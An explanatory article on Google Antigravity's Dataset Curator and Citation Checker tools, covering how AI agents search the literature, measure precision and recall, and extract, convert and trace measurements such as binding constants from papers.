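# Dataset Curator and Citation Checker: Google Antigravity's tools for extracting data from papers and checking citations

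## What did Google add to Antigravity in December 2026?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, released Dataset Curator and Citation Checker on 1 December 2026. The two tools work with scientific papers and are additions to Antigravity, the company's platform for running and supervising AI agents. Mazumdar, Willmore, Cemgil and Welbl (2026) announced them in *Google Antigravity*, on the laboratory's blog.

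Google added two tools, Dataset Curator and Citation Checker, and upgraded Paper Finder, an older tool that searches for papers. Dataset Curator collects measurements from many papers into one table and records the source of each value. Citation Checker assesses whether a paper supports the claim it is cited for. All three tools belong to Antigravity's Scientific Literature plugin, as Abdullahi reported in *Google Antigravity Adds Citation Checks and Data Extraction* (2026).

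Suppose a chemist writing a review article wants every published value for how well a certain family of materials conducts heat. One paper has the number in a table, another has it in a sentence, and a third has it on the fourth sheet of a supplementary spreadsheet, in different units. Somebody has to open each file and copy out the values. That work can take weeks, and according to Abdullahi, Google DeepMind says that Dataset Curator can cut it to hours. A fair comparison would include the time the chemist spends checking the finished table.

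Google's interest in this kind of work predates Antigravity. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind essay, describes an early demonstration in which the laboratory's science team used Gemini to find and extract specific data from the most relevant of 200,000 papers within a day. The description gives no error rate. Griffin, Wallace and colleagues expected such abilities to improve steadily as models learned to handle longer texts and use citations better.

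*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google and Google DeepMind, drew on 15 million Gemini interactions and a survey of more than 600 scientists. Nearly half of those surveyed reported using some form of AI every day, and scientists estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial demand for verification of AI output. These are scientists' own estimates, in a study by a company that sells the tools, but the pattern is plausible because checking takes up more of the job when drafting and searching take less time. Citation Checker is meant to help with checking, but its verdicts are also AI output, and somebody has to decide how many of them to check.

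### Agents, skills and plugins

A language model such as Gemini takes in text and images and produces text. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as search, files and code. The software around the model passes each request to the right tool and returns the result, and the model then produces the next step, until the task is finished or a person stops it. A chatbot without tools can answer the chemist's question only from what it learned in training. An agent can search a database, download the papers, run a script that extracts their tables, and write the values to a spreadsheet. The drawback is that an early mistake, such as misreading a unit, carries through to every later calculation that depends on it.

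Antigravity is where a user starts and monitors such agents. Google markets it mainly to software developers, and the menu on its website lists science under "Other Roles", next to finance and marketing. It comes as a desktop app, a code editor and a command-line program, among other forms. Google has also included it in the Gemini app for Mac computers since 13 October 2026, as Li reported in *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS* (2026). *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026) shows new users the usual steps of creating a project, having the agent plan the task, watching it work and reviewing the changes. Permissions and a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, limit what the agent can access.

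Dataset Curator and Citation Checker are skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for them. In Google DeepMind's earlier science skills, each folder holds a file named SKILL.md with the main instructions, a set of helper scripts and, optionally, some reference documents, according to CodeKK, a site that copies the documentation of open-source projects. A few labelled lines at the top of SKILL.md give the skill's name and a short description of when to use it.

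The agent normally starts with only the short description of each skill, because it may have dozens of skills available and loading all of their instructions at once would fill its working input with irrelevant text. When a request matches a description, the agent loads that skill's full SKILL.md, follows its instructions, and runs a script or opens a reference file when instructed.

One of Google DeepMind's older skills, for example, retrieves protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, the laboratory's structure-prediction system. According to the description reproduced on Tessl's directory page, *google-deepmind/science-skills*, the agent should use the skill when the user supplies an accession ID from UniProt, a protein database, and wants to know, for instance, how confident the prediction is. If the user gives only a protein's name, a gene name or a sequence, the agent should ask for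 the ID first. This restriction is sensible because one name can cover related proteins in several species, and an agent that guessed could analyze the wrong protein.

The same directory entry lists a clean security scan for this skill and has a note under impact that no evaluation scenarios have been run. A folder of instructions can be safe to install without improving an agent's answers, and only a test on real tasks would show whether it improves them.

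A skill changes an agent's instructions and tools but not the underlying model, whose numerical weights were set in training. A citation-checking skill can direct the agent to read a paper's full text, including tables and supplements, instead of only the abstract, and to record the passage behind each verdict. It can also include a script that looks up references in a catalogue the same way every time. If the model is poor at reading scanned tables or misinterprets confidence intervals, the skill can only work around the weakness, for example by having the agent take the number from a spreadsheet. Written instructions are also less binding than a script, because the model may skip a step or apply it loosely.

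A tester therefore can't measure a skill's accuracy by itself, only its accuracy with a particular model on a particular set of papers. Switching to another model may raise or lower that accuracy, even if the skill's files stay the same.

A plugin is a package that adds a group of related skills and tools to Antigravity. *Google launches cloud developer plugin for Antigravity* (Sugue, 2026) describes Google's Cloud Developer plugin, which connects coding agents to current documentation for the company's cloud services so that they make fewer errors, such as using outdated commands. The plugin also blocks changes that would cost money until the user approves them. A plugin can therefore give an agent information more recent than the model's training and require a person's approval for some actions. On 29 October 2026, Google opened a central directory of plugins from Google and other companies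 with its *Plugin Marketplace in Antigravity*. The plugins built by Google included one named Science.

Writing a skill takes no special access, and two skills are already called Citation Checker. Turner (2026), in *Agent Skill*, published the other one on 6 December, and it has no connection with Google's. It checks citations and references for consistency and correctness, then produces a ranked list of problems with suggested fixes. Turner adds his references by hand in a reference manager, so he has little worry about citing a paper that does not exist. He is more concerned about human errors, such as making a claim stronger than its evidence or citing the wrong paper by the right authors. For example, he had cited a 2009 article by Vicens and Bourne when he meant their 2007 one. A test result for "Citation Checker" could refer to either skill, so it is worth checking which one was tested.

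### From Science Skills to the literature tools

The December release is the latest in a series that began in May 2026. That month, *Gemini for Science*, by Kohli and Matias, introduced a collection named Science Skills for Antigravity, along with three experimental research tools on Google Labs, the company's site for early products. Science Skills gave agents access to more than 30 databases and tools, mostly from the life sciences. An agent could look up a protein in UniProt or fetch a predicted structure from AlphaFold's database without the user having to learn each service's query format.

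Google DeepMind published the collection as open source. According to Summarised Essays' *Google DeepMind Science Skills* (2026), it carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files, including for commercial purposes. It also has a notice that it is not an official Google product, a common disclaimer on code that a company shares without promising to support it. Some skills need an API key, a personal access code that the user gets from the database's operator.

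The collection already covered the literature to some extent. Vibe Index's *google-deepmind/science-skills* lists 38 skills from before the December release, including separate ones for arXiv (a server for preprints), OpenAlex (an open catalogue of scholarly work) and PubMed (the main index of biomedical papers). These mostly help an agent query one source and handle the results. Dataset Curator and Citation Checker help with the work that follows once the papers have been found, which is harder to check. A user can quickly see that a search returned papers on the wrong subject, but has to open the paper to see that a row in a table wrongly holds the value for the control group.

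During the autumn, Google DeepMind published a series of posts that applied Antigravity to particular sciences. *Google Antigravity* (Tian, Bileschi and colleagues, 15 October 2026) presented Antigravity as a workbench for finding, evaluating and ranking new antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that can kill microbes. *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 3 November 2026) introduced Cheminformatics Skills, which agents use to search collections of compounds and propose stiffened versions of macrocycles, large ring-shaped molecules of interest as drugs. A release for mass spectrometry, a technique that identifies molecules by the mass of their charged fragments, came out in the same two months.

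Press accounts of these demonstrations need some care. Tian and colleagues put the peptide work at "hours". Cross (2026), in *Google DeepMind Drug Design AI Cuts Weeks to Minutes*, wrote that the platform had produced a new peptide candidate in minutes, but the article's summary gives "days". The three figures may refer to different parts of the work, but someone who reads only the headline will see only the most flattering one. A candidate is also just a proposed molecule, and it takes laboratory experiments to find out whether it kills anything. The "weeks to hours" figure for Dataset Curator is similarly unclear, because it could refer to the time needed to produce a first table or one that a scientist has checked and would publish.

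The literature tools could be useful in more fields than the peptide and chemistry releases, such as the skill for macrocycles. Almost every field has measurements scattered across papers, and every field has citations, so the possible users include economists and ecologists as well as drug designers. This breadth also makes the tools harder to evaluate. Papers in different fields lay out their tables differently and have different conventions for what a citation should establish, so good results on clinical trials would be only weak evidence that the tools work in materials science.

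### Access, price and code

Anyone can download Antigravity from Google's website. To add the older Science plugin, a user opens the Customizations menu, finds Science under "Build with Google" and clicks Add, according to the instructions on CodeKK. Users can instead install the Science Skills bundle with a one-line command. The Scientific Literature plugin presumably installs in much the same way as the Science plugin.

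The price of the two new skills, the models they run on and the status of their code are all unconfirmed. Known details about the rest of Antigravity give some guidance on each.

Google offers 10,000 scientists the platform's highest usage tier free of charge, according to *Gemini for Science*, its page for researchers. But in November it restricted a new Robotics plugin to paying AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers, as EconoTimes reported in *Google Limits Antigravity Robotics Plugin to Paid AI Subscribers*. The literature tools may have different terms, but the restriction shows that access to Antigravity doesn't always include access to a given plugin. Usage quotas also matter. Reading several hundred papers in full takes far more computation than answering a question, so a scientist on a small allowance could run out partway through a dataset even if the skill itself is free.

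Antigravity offers a choice of models. The guide by Copes covers Gemini 4, an option named Orchestrator, and others. If the literature skills work with any of them, two laboratories using different models could get different verdicts from Citation Checker on the same manuscript, so a published result would need to name the model to be useful to others.

Access to the code matters most to people who want to evaluate the tools. Google DeepMind's earlier Science Skills are public, including the full text of each SKILL.md file. If the December skills are public too, outsiders can read how Citation Checker is instructed to decide whether a source supports a claim, and what Dataset Curator is instructed to do when two tables in one paper disagree. Without the files, they can still test the tools on papers with known answers, but they have to guess what causes any pattern in the errors.

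### Precision and recall

Researchers usually score both kinds of tool on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the items a tool returns or flags that are right. Recall is the share it finds of all the items it should have returned or flagged.

In a hypothetical manuscript with 100 citations, 10 do not support the claims attached to them. A checker flags 12 citations, of which 8 are bad and 4 are sound.

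$$\text{precision} = \frac{8}{12} \approx 67\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{8}{10} = 80\%$$

For the author, this means 4 false alarms to look into and 2 bad citations that go to print.

It is easy to raise either precision or recall at the expense of the other. A checker that flagged all 100 citations would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. One that flagged only the most blatant error would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. Accuracy, the share of all 100 citations that the tool classifies correctly, is even less informative here. The checker in the example scores 94%, but one that never flagged anything would score 90%.

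Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose the same checker, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, goes through 1,000 citations of which only 20 are bad. It catches 16 of them and raises about 44 false alarms, so its precision drops to roughly 27%. Precision measured on a test set with many planted errors will therefore be higher than what a careful author would see in practice.

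A dataset's precision is the share of its values that are correct, and its recall is the share of the relevant values in the papers that it records correctly. Provenance, the record of where each value came from, helps much more with precision than with recall. Scientists can trace a suspicious number to its page and find the mistake, but the table has no record of the measurements that the tool missed.

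## How do the tools find and open the right papers?

If Dataset Curator's search misses a paper, the dataset will lack that paper's data. Citation Checker has less searching to do because the reference list already names the cited paper, but it still needs the full text. It can't check a claim that rests on a table in the paper if it has only the abstract.

Better evidence can change a model's verdict even when the model and its instructions stay the same. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a study led from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), tested this on 419 claims about interactions between proteins. With a single prompt and evidence from PubMed and Semantic Scholar, another index of papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts' verdict on 51% of claims. With evidence from Librarian, EMBL's own search system, it agreed on 66%. Each claim needed evidence from several papers,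 so the task was harder than checking one citation.

Google's tool for this step is Paper Finder, but it is unconfirmed what the December upgrade changed. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has an unrelated tool with the same name, and 2025 test results for "Paper Finder" are about that tool.

### How an agent searches

An ordinary search engine runs one query and returns a list within seconds. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, uses the term "deep search" for tools that run several searches in turn and use AI to evaluate the results, which takes minutes or even hours. Tay counts Ai2's Paper Finder and Google's Scholar Labs, an AI interface to Google Scholar, as deep search tools. These tools work in roughly five steps, though the details differ.

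The agent turns the question into several queries because authors use different names for the same thing. One paper may use the gene symbol TP53 and another the protein name p53, so a search for one name can miss the paper that uses the other. Librarian writes up to seven queries for each question. Some are plain keywords, and others search one field of the record, such as the organism or the chemical. A script then checks the syntax and drops malformed queries.

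Next, the agent runs the queries against one or more indexes. Librarian uses keyword search and accepts up to 50 papers from each query, for a maximum of 350 before it removes duplicates. Other systems convert passages into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and retrieve the passages closest to the question. Vector search can find a relevant paper that shares no words with the query, but it needs its own large store (about 744 gigabytes for one system, OpenScholar), and a user can't easily see why a passage matched. Scientists can include a keyword query in their methods section so others can rerun it, which matters for a dataset they intend to publish.

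The third step is screening. Librarian splits each full text into paragraphs, ranks them by how well their words match the question, and passes up to 16 per paper to a language model. The model picks out the sentences relevant to the question and returns their ID numbers instead of retyping them, which saves computation and prevents the model from misquoting the paper. Librarian also records which query found each sentence. Screening improves precision, but any relevant paper rejected at this step is lost.

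An agent can then follow references from the good papers it already has, either backwards to the works they cite or forwards to later works that cite them. This can turn up papers that its searches missed because they use different wording. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), Ai2's set of tests for research agents, includes a tool for looking up citations alongside the usual search tools. Librarian does not follow references in either direction.

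Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop searching. Librarian stops after one round and leaves any further searching to the agent that called it. ProClaim, a claim-checking system that EMBL also tested, uses a classifier to judge whether the evidence is sufficient for a verdict, and searches again if it isn't. That rule suits claims, which three good papers may settle. A dataset should include every relevant paper, so a better rule there is to continue until several new queries in a row find nothing relevant.

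### What the indexes contain

Google DeepMind's earlier Science Skills can search bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, as well as arXiv, OpenAlex and PubMed, according to Vibe Index's *science skills*. These sources and Europe PMC, which Librarian searches, differ greatly in how much text an agent can read.

| Source | Fields | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex | All | Mainly catalogue records, with links to free copies where they exist |
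| PubMed | Biomedicine | Abstracts, with links to the full text elsewhere |
| Europe PMC | Life sciences | 11.9 million full texts, 40.7 million PubMed abstracts and 1.2 million preprint records |
| arXiv | Mainly physics, mathematics and computer science | Nearly every paper |
| bioRxiv | Biology | Nearly every paper |

The Europe PMC numbers, which come from *EMBL AI Librarian*, imply that an agent searching there can read the full text of at most about 29% of the papers whose abstracts it can find. For the rest, Librarian has only the abstract. It also treats tables as plain text and ignores figures and supplementary files, so it would miss a value on the fourth sheet of a supplementary spreadsheet, even in an open-access paper.

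The preprint servers are more open, but they may not have the version that an author cites. Authors often correct numbers or add experiments during peer review, so an agent that checks a citation of the journal article against the preprint could wrongly report an error or miss one. The record of where a value came from should include the paper's version.

A subscription lets people read an article, but many publishers' licences restrict automated bulk downloading or require users to go through the publisher's own interface. A publisher may suspend a university's access if a script on the university's network downloads hundreds of papers in an afternoon. The law on text mining, the automated analysis of large numbers of documents, also varies. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and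 a contract can't take that right away. Companies may also mine works they can lawfully access, unless the publisher has opted out. In the United States, the legality of mining usually depends on fair use, which courts decide case by case.

For a small project, such as checking the 60 references in a manuscript, it is often practical to download the papers by hand and give the files to the agent. This is much less practical for a dataset drawn from 600 papers, and downloading by hand takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

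### How much of the literature do agents find?

Bragg and colleagues tested paper search in two ways and got very different results. One test used 75 biology questions, each answerable from a single target paper. Ai2's Paper Finder returned the target paper in its first 30 results for 90.7% of the questions. A general-purpose agent did so for 82.7% when running on GPT-5 and 57.3% when running on o3, an older OpenAI model.

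The other test, PaperFindingBench, mostly used computer science queries that call for every paper matching a description. Ai2's Paper Finder scored 39.7 out of 100 and the GPT-5 agent 26.4. Scores were lower than on the first test partly because Ai2 deliberately chose many queries that its own tool had struggled with. The models are also old. Paper Finder ran on Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o, and the jump in scores from o3 to GPT-5 suggests that a current model would do better on both tests.

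The 39.7 is also not a recall of 39.7%. For most of the queries, the score is the harmonic mean of an estimated recall, $R$, and a measure of ranking quality, $N$, which is higher when the relevant papers come near the top:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2RN}{R+N}$$

On a single query, a tool that ranked its results very well ($N = 0.9$) but found only a quarter of the papers ($R = 0.25$) would score about 0.39, the same as a tool with 0.39 on both measures. The recall is itself a rough estimate, because nobody knows how many relevant papers exist. To estimate that number, Ai2 ran several lenient versions of its own tool, pooled the results, and multiplied the size of the pool by a factor between 2 and 10 to allow for papers that every version had missed. This method is sensible but partly guesswork. The scores are good for comparing agents, but a scientist can't use them to work out what share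 of the literature is missing from a table.

The first test has a different weakness, because it leaves out questions whose papers are missing from the index. The original question set, LitQA2, has 199 questions, and Ai2 kept only the 85 whose target paper was in its searchable collection (10 of these went into a separate development set). EMBL used the same question set to test Librarian and kept the 91 questions whose paper Europe PMC has in full. Both teams had good reason to do this, as they wanted to measure the search and not the collection. But each left out more than half of the questions, so the results don't show how often a scientist would fail to get a paper because the index lacks it.

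On those 91 questions, GPT-5.4 answered 78.9% correctly with Librarian, 70.3% with ordinary web search and 17.6% from memory. When it gave an answer with Librarian, the answer was right 82.6% of the time. That figure measures the precision of the answers, not of the search results, and *EMBL AI Librarian* gives no figure for the share of all relevant papers that the system finds. The comparison is still useful for Citation Checker because the questions were designed so that an abstract alone could not answer them, and a model that relied on memory would be very poor at checking such details.

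Two benchmarks from 2026 are closer to what a dataset needs. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), agents had better precision than simpler search methods on all four types of query, but their recall within the first 100 results fell as the number of correct papers grew. This is a problem for Dataset Curator, which typically collects values from many papers. An agent can answer a narrow question after finding a few of the right papers, but when it builds a dataset, every paper it misses leaves measurements out of the table.

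*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests agents on a harder task, finding papers that could inspire new research, and helps show where they fail. A standard search tool returned 70% of the target papers in its first 100 results. The agents found almost none of the remaining 30%, and about half of all the targets never came up in any agent's searches. Follow-up searches occasionally turned up a paper that had ranked far down the list, but others narrowed to a subtopic and missed the targets. The agents also dropped many of the targets they did find. They usually understood why a target paper mattered once they had it, so the problem was mostly in searching and ranking. Papers that report a given measurement should be easier to find than papers that inspire an idea, so I would not assume the 70% applies to Dataset Curator.

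The agent should screen a long list from a plain search as well as the short lists from its own queries.

### What this means for a complete dataset

Losses at each step multiply. If a search finds a share $s$ of the relevant papers and the agent can open a share $a$ of those, then the share of relevant papers in the dataset is at most

$$s \times a$$

Suppose 200 papers report the value the chemist wants. A search that finds 80% of them returns 160. If the agent can open 70% of those, it can read 112, or 56% of the total. It may also make mistakes in reading them.

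Older papers, papers behind paywalls and papers with unusual terminology are also more likely to be missing. If the older papers used a less accurate instrument, for example, the average in the table will differ from the average in the literature, and adding more easy-to-find papers won't correct the difference.

Scientists can estimate the size of the hole before they rely on the table. One way is to take the reference list of an earlier review and count how many of its relevant papers the agent finds without seeing the list. This probably flatters the agent, because papers in reviews tend to be well known. Another is to run two searches that are as different as possible, say keywords in one index and citation links in another. If the first finds 120 relevant papers, the second finds 100, and 80 are in both, the estimated total is

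$$\frac{120 \times 100}{80} = 150$$

The two searches found 140 different papers between them, so about 10 are probably still missing. This estimate assumes the searches are independent, but both tend to miss the same obscure papers, so the true number of missing papers is higher.

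## How does Dataset Curator turn papers into a dataset?

After an agent has collected the papers, it has to find the measurements in them and put them into one table. Dataset Curator does this in three steps, according to Abdullahi. In the first, schema alignment, the scientist and the agent agree on a schema, which lists the table's columns and the meaning, unit and permitted values of each. The details of the other two steps are unconfirmed, as are any test results, but a tool of this kind has to extract the values, convert them to common units, check them and record where each came from.

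### Where the measurements are

Abdullahi says that tables in PDFs and supplementary Excel files with several tabs make extraction slow. A PDF usually stores a table as characters at positions on a page, without marking which ones form a row or column. Software has to infer the rows and columns from the spacing, and it can make mistakes when a heading spans two columns or the table continues on the next page. A model can instead read an image of the page, which keeps the layout, but it may misread a digit.

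Some older PDFs encode the Greek letter µ in a special font, and text extraction turns it into an "m". A concentration of 0.025 µM (micromolar) then becomes 0.025 mM (millimolar), which is 1,000 times higher. Column headings can also be misread, even when the text is extracted correctly. Under the heading "Kd × 10⁹ (M)", an entry of 25 normally means 25 × 10⁻⁹ M, because the authors multiplied their values by 10⁹ before printing them. Other authors write "× 10⁻⁹" in the heading to express the same scaling.

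Each number in a spreadsheet is exact and has a cell address, but the information needed to interpret it may be elsewhere. One tab may explain the abbreviations used in all the others. A grey background may mark the samples that the authors excluded, and a script that reads only the cell contents will miss this. Excel can also change the data. It used to turn the gene symbol SEPT2 into 2 September, and in 2020 the committee that names human genes changed the symbol to SEPTIN2 to prevent this.

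Some values never appear as numbers. If a paper shows a value only as a point on a graph, the agent has to estimate it from the axes. On a logarithmic axis that spans 1 to 10,000 nM in 8 centimetres, placing the point 1 millimetre too high raises the estimate by about 12%. Authors may also write that a mutant protein bound a drug "five times more weakly" than the normal one, so the agent has to find the normal protein's value and multiply it by five. Both kinds of value can be useful, but the dataset should label them as estimated or calculated.

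### Agreeing on the columns

Suppose a scientist wants a dataset of how strongly various drugs bind to a protein. The usual measure is the dissociation constant, or Kd, the concentration at which a drug occupies half of the protein's binding sites. A lower Kd means tighter binding. Some papers give the association constant instead, which is 1 divided by Kd, so an association constant of 4 × 10⁷ per molar is the same as a Kd of 25 nM (nanomolar). Many others give an IC50, the concentration that halves the protein's activity in a particular test. An IC50 is also in nanomolar, but it depends on how the test is set up, so it doesn't belong in the same column as Kd.

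The agent can read a few papers and propose columns, but the scientist has to decide which quantities count as the same and which experimental conditions matter. Without a rule about IC50, an agent might copy every number correctly and still produce a column that mixes two quantities. The written schema becomes part of the record, so anyone who uses the dataset can see these decisions.

They also have to agree on what one row stands for. *Literature Insights*, a separate Google Labs tool, also finds papers and puts the results in a table. One row per paper is often enough for an overview of a field, but a dataset of measurements may need dozens of rows per paper, one for each combination of drug, protein and temperature.

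A good way to choose the columns is to start from the planned analysis. *QuWARTS* (Mazumder, Cho and Fariha, 2026) addresses a similar problem in business documents such as financial reports and legal contracts. Its authors argue that when a system extracts data without regard to the questions users will ask, the columns often don't fit those questions and the same thing appears under several names, so totals come out wrong and tables can't be linked. Their system designs the columns around users' past queries. A scientist starting a new dataset has no past queries, but can sketch the graph that the dataset is for. If one axis is temperature, then temperature needs its own column of numbers and can't go under "notes".

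Some fields have already settled much of this. Specialists who compare the anatomy of species, for example, have a standard file format, NEXUS. *Advancing FAIR data management through AI-assisted curation of morphological data matrices* (Berardini, 2026) describes an extraction tool that writes its results in that format.

Trying the schema on a few papers by hand also helps. Magas did this in December 2025 for a personal project that uses AI agents to collect the properties of cryoprotective agents, the chemicals that protect cells during freezing. Magas read some papers and noted the relevant values, then refined a prompt until a model returned the same kinds of information from different PDFs, before automating the process. A scientist who discovers after 10 papers that acidity affects the results can easily add a column, but after 600 papers the agent has to go back through all of them.

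### Extracting and checking the values

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Document-to-Database*, define the task more formally. Their system, DataMosaic, starts from a collection of documents $F$, a schema $E$ and a set of constraints $\Sigma$, and builds a database $D$:

$$(F, E, \Sigma) \longrightarrow D$$

Constraints are rules that the whole database has to obey. In the binding dataset, two constraints might be that every Kd is above zero and that no two rows describe the same measurement. A model that reads one passage at a time can check that a Kd is above zero, but it can't check for duplicates because it can't see the other rows. It also can't tell that a compound identified by a code number in a 2015 paper is the same drug that a 2022 paper calls by its brand name.

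DataMosaic therefore works in a loop. It extracts the data, checks them against the constraints, repairs some of the problems, and re-extracts data from particular passages. Zhang and colleagues found that this substantially reduced the number of constraint violations and produced more accurate databases than strong competing systems. Magas's tool had no such loop at first, so the model couldn't correct the slight mistakes it made partway through a run. This made it hard to extend the tool beyond cryoprotective agents.

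A scientific dataset needs more careful constraints than a financial one. A company has one revenue figure for a given year, so if two figures turn up, at least one is wrong or measures something else. But two laboratories can both do good work and get Kds of 25 nM and 40 nM for the same drug and protein. A rule that allowed only one value per pair would push the system to delete a real disagreement. It would be safer to allow one value for each combination of paper, drug, protein, method and temperature. Even good constraints miss some errors, such as a Kd of 25 nM recorded as 52 nM, which breaks no rule.

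Many of these checks don't need AI. *Harnessing automation and AI tools to advance data curation* (Macneil, 2026) summarizes a meeting in London in October 2026 where research data curators compared how they use automation. They found that simple rule-based checks are often sufficient and easier to set up than complex AI processes, and that human expertise is still essential. This suggests dividing the work of any extraction agent so that the model finds "0.025 µM" in the paper, a script converts it, and a person reviews whatever the script flags.

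### An example with four papers

The following example is an illustration, and the papers are invented. A scientist wants the Kd of one drug for one protein, and agrees this schema with the agent:

| Column | Meaning | Unit or permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Kd | Dissociation constant; no IC50 values | nM |
| Limit | Whether the value is exact or only a bound | =, < or > |
| Temperature | Temperature during the measurement | °C, or "not reported" |
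| Method | Technique used to measure binding | From a fixed list |
| Origin | Whether the authors measured the value or took it from another paper | "measured" or "quoted" |

The "Limit" column is there because authors often write "> 10,000 nM" when binding is too weak to measure. Without that column, the agent would have to drop the result or record it as exactly 10,000 nM.

Paper A gives the Kd as 25 nM and Paper B as 0.025 µM. Paper C gives a pKd of 7.6. The pKd is a logarithmic version of the same quantity, with Kd in moles per litre:

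$$\text{p}K_d = -\log_{10} K_d \qquad -\log_{10}(25 \times 10^{-9}) = 7.60$$

A script converts a pKd back to nanomolar by calculating $10^{\,9-\text{p}K_d}$, so 7.6 becomes 25.1 nM. Paper D gives 60 nM, but measured at body temperature.

| Paper | Value as printed | Conversion | Kd (nM) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 nM | None | 25 | 25 |
| B | 0.025 µM | × 1,000 | 25 | 25 |
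| C | pKd 7.6 | $10^{\,9-7.6}$ | 25 | 25 |
| D | 60 nM | None | 60 | 37 |

Paper C's value is less exact than the others. A pKd of 7.6 could have been rounded from anything between 7.55 and 7.65, which corresponds to a Kd between about 22 and 28 nM. An entry of 25.1 nM would suggest more precision than the paper reports. Keeping the printed value next to the converted one lets later users see how precise the original was.

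The first three values also agree suspiciously well. Paper C may have converted Paper A's 25 nM to the logarithmic scale instead of making its own measurement. If so, the table has only two independent measurements at 25 °C, and an average would count Paper A twice. To fill in the "Origin" column, the agent has to read the text around the number and follow any citation it finds there.

The scientist should also decide in advance how to average values. For drugs with Kd values of 10 nM and 1,000 nM, the ordinary mean is 505 nM. Averaging the pKd values, 8 and 6, gives 7, which is 100 nM. Researchers often prefer the logarithmic average because binding strengths range over many factors of ten. Either method is defensible, but the dataset should use the same one throughout.

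### What to do with the fourth paper

Averaging Paper D's value with the other three gives about 34 nM, which isn't the value at either temperature. Leaving Paper D out gives a value for 25 °C alone but discards the only measurement at body temperature, which may be more relevant for a drug. Usually the best option is to keep Paper D's row, with its temperature recorded, and select the rows needed for each analysis.

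The scientist could also try to convert Paper D's value to 25 °C. The van 't Hoff equation relates the dissociation constants at two temperatures, here in kelvins:

$$\ln\frac{K_{37}}{K_{25}} = \frac{\Delta H}{R}\left(\frac{1}{298.15} - \frac{1}{310.15}\right)$$

$R$ is the gas constant, and $\Delta H$ is the heat absorbed when the drug and the protein separate. If $\Delta H$ is 50 kilojoules per mole, 60 nM at 37 °C becomes about 27 nM at 25 °C, and Paper D agrees well with the others. If $\Delta H$ is 20 kilojoules per mole, it becomes about 44 nM, and there is a real discrepancy to explain. Many papers don't report $\Delta H$, and the equation assumes that it stays constant between the two temperatures, which is only roughly true for proteins. An agent should not do this calculation with a guessed $\Delta H$ and then record the result as a measurement.

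Converting a value to a different temperature requires a small scientific model with its own assumptions, unlike converting micromolar to nanomolar, which is exact and reversible. The scientist therefore has to approve the temperature conversion, and the dataset has to keep the original value.

A paper can also give different values for the same measurement, such as 25 nM in the abstract and 52 nM in the table, probably because somebody swapped two digits. A scientist might give tables priority over abstracts, since authors usually copy numbers from the table to the abstract. Even then, the agent should record both values and flag the conflict, because the supplementary data may show which is right. If it doesn't, the scientist can write to the authors.

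### Tracing a value back to its source

How useful Dataset Curator's provenance records are depends on how detailed they are. A link to a 12-page paper with six supplementary files leaves most of the searching to the reader. A good entry for Paper C's value would contain something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Paper | Paper C, journal version, with its permanent identifier |
| Location | Supplementary file 2, tab "Binding", cell F14 |
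| Heading and value | "pKd", 7.6 |
| Conditions | 25 °C, from the note in cell A2 |
| Conversion | $10^{\,9-7.6}$ = 25.1, rounded to 25 nM |
| Extraction | Model, version of the schema, and date |
| Check | Name of the person who checked it, or "unchecked" |

The temperature has its own location because it comes from a different cell. Papers often put conditions in a footnote or the methods section, several pages away from the numbers. If the entry covers only the Kd, a person can confirm the 7.6 without noticing that the agent took the temperature from the wrong experiment.

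Having a script open cell F14 and confirm that it contains 7.6 is more reliable than having the agent generate the location like any other text, because that location might be wrong too. For a PDF, the script can search the page for the number, and the tool can save an image of the table with the row highlighted. Neither method works well for a point on a graph, where the best record is the figure with the estimated point drawn on it.

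Provenance also makes corrections easier. If the journal retracts Paper A, or a user finds that the script misread every µ from one publisher, a full record lets the scientist list the affected rows and extract only those again. If the scientist decides halfway through to accept "quoted" values, they can use the recorded schema version to see which papers the agent read under the old rule.

### Earlier and similar systems

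Google DeepMind's demonstration with 200,000 papers is an early example of this kind of work. In their essay, Griffin and colleagues describe three parts: finding the data, extracting them and "populating" them, which presumably means filling in fields the team had chosen in advance. They don't say what kind of data these were or how many papers proved relevant. A person who spent one minute on each of the 200,000 abstracts would need about 3,300 hours to screen them, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

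Griffin and colleagues' broader reason for their interest was that science has a chronic shortage of data on most of the natural and social world. They argued that models able to handle images, video and audio could extract data from publications, archives and even instructional videos. Most of these sources are harder to cite precisely than a spreadsheet. For a video, the equivalent of a cell address would be a time and a place on the screen.

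AgentXtract, from a team led by researchers at Penn State University, is a useful comparison with Dataset Curator. Mulhollem (2026) reports in *Can AI help discover new food physics?* that the system collected more than 4,000 records of the physical properties of foods in 30 minutes. Several agents with different skills extract numbers from tables, figures and equations, then validate, standardise and organise them in a database. Food engineers choose the sources and set the quality standards. The team tried 10 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the system and compared their output with data that experts had verified by hand. Anthropic's AI for Science Program paid for part of the work.

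AgentXtract covers a narrow subject, which makes some of this easier because its developers know which properties they want and which conditions affect them. For example, a food's dielectric properties, which determine how it heats in a microwave oven, depend on the frequency, so a record without a frequency is of little use. Dataset Curator has to work for many subjects, which is why agreeing on the schema comes first.

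Equations need particular care. Authors often publish a formula fitted to their measurements, and a tool can then use it to calculate a value at any temperature. In a table, those values look just like measurements, and they may lie outside the range that the authors tested. A dataset that includes calculated values should have a column to mark them.

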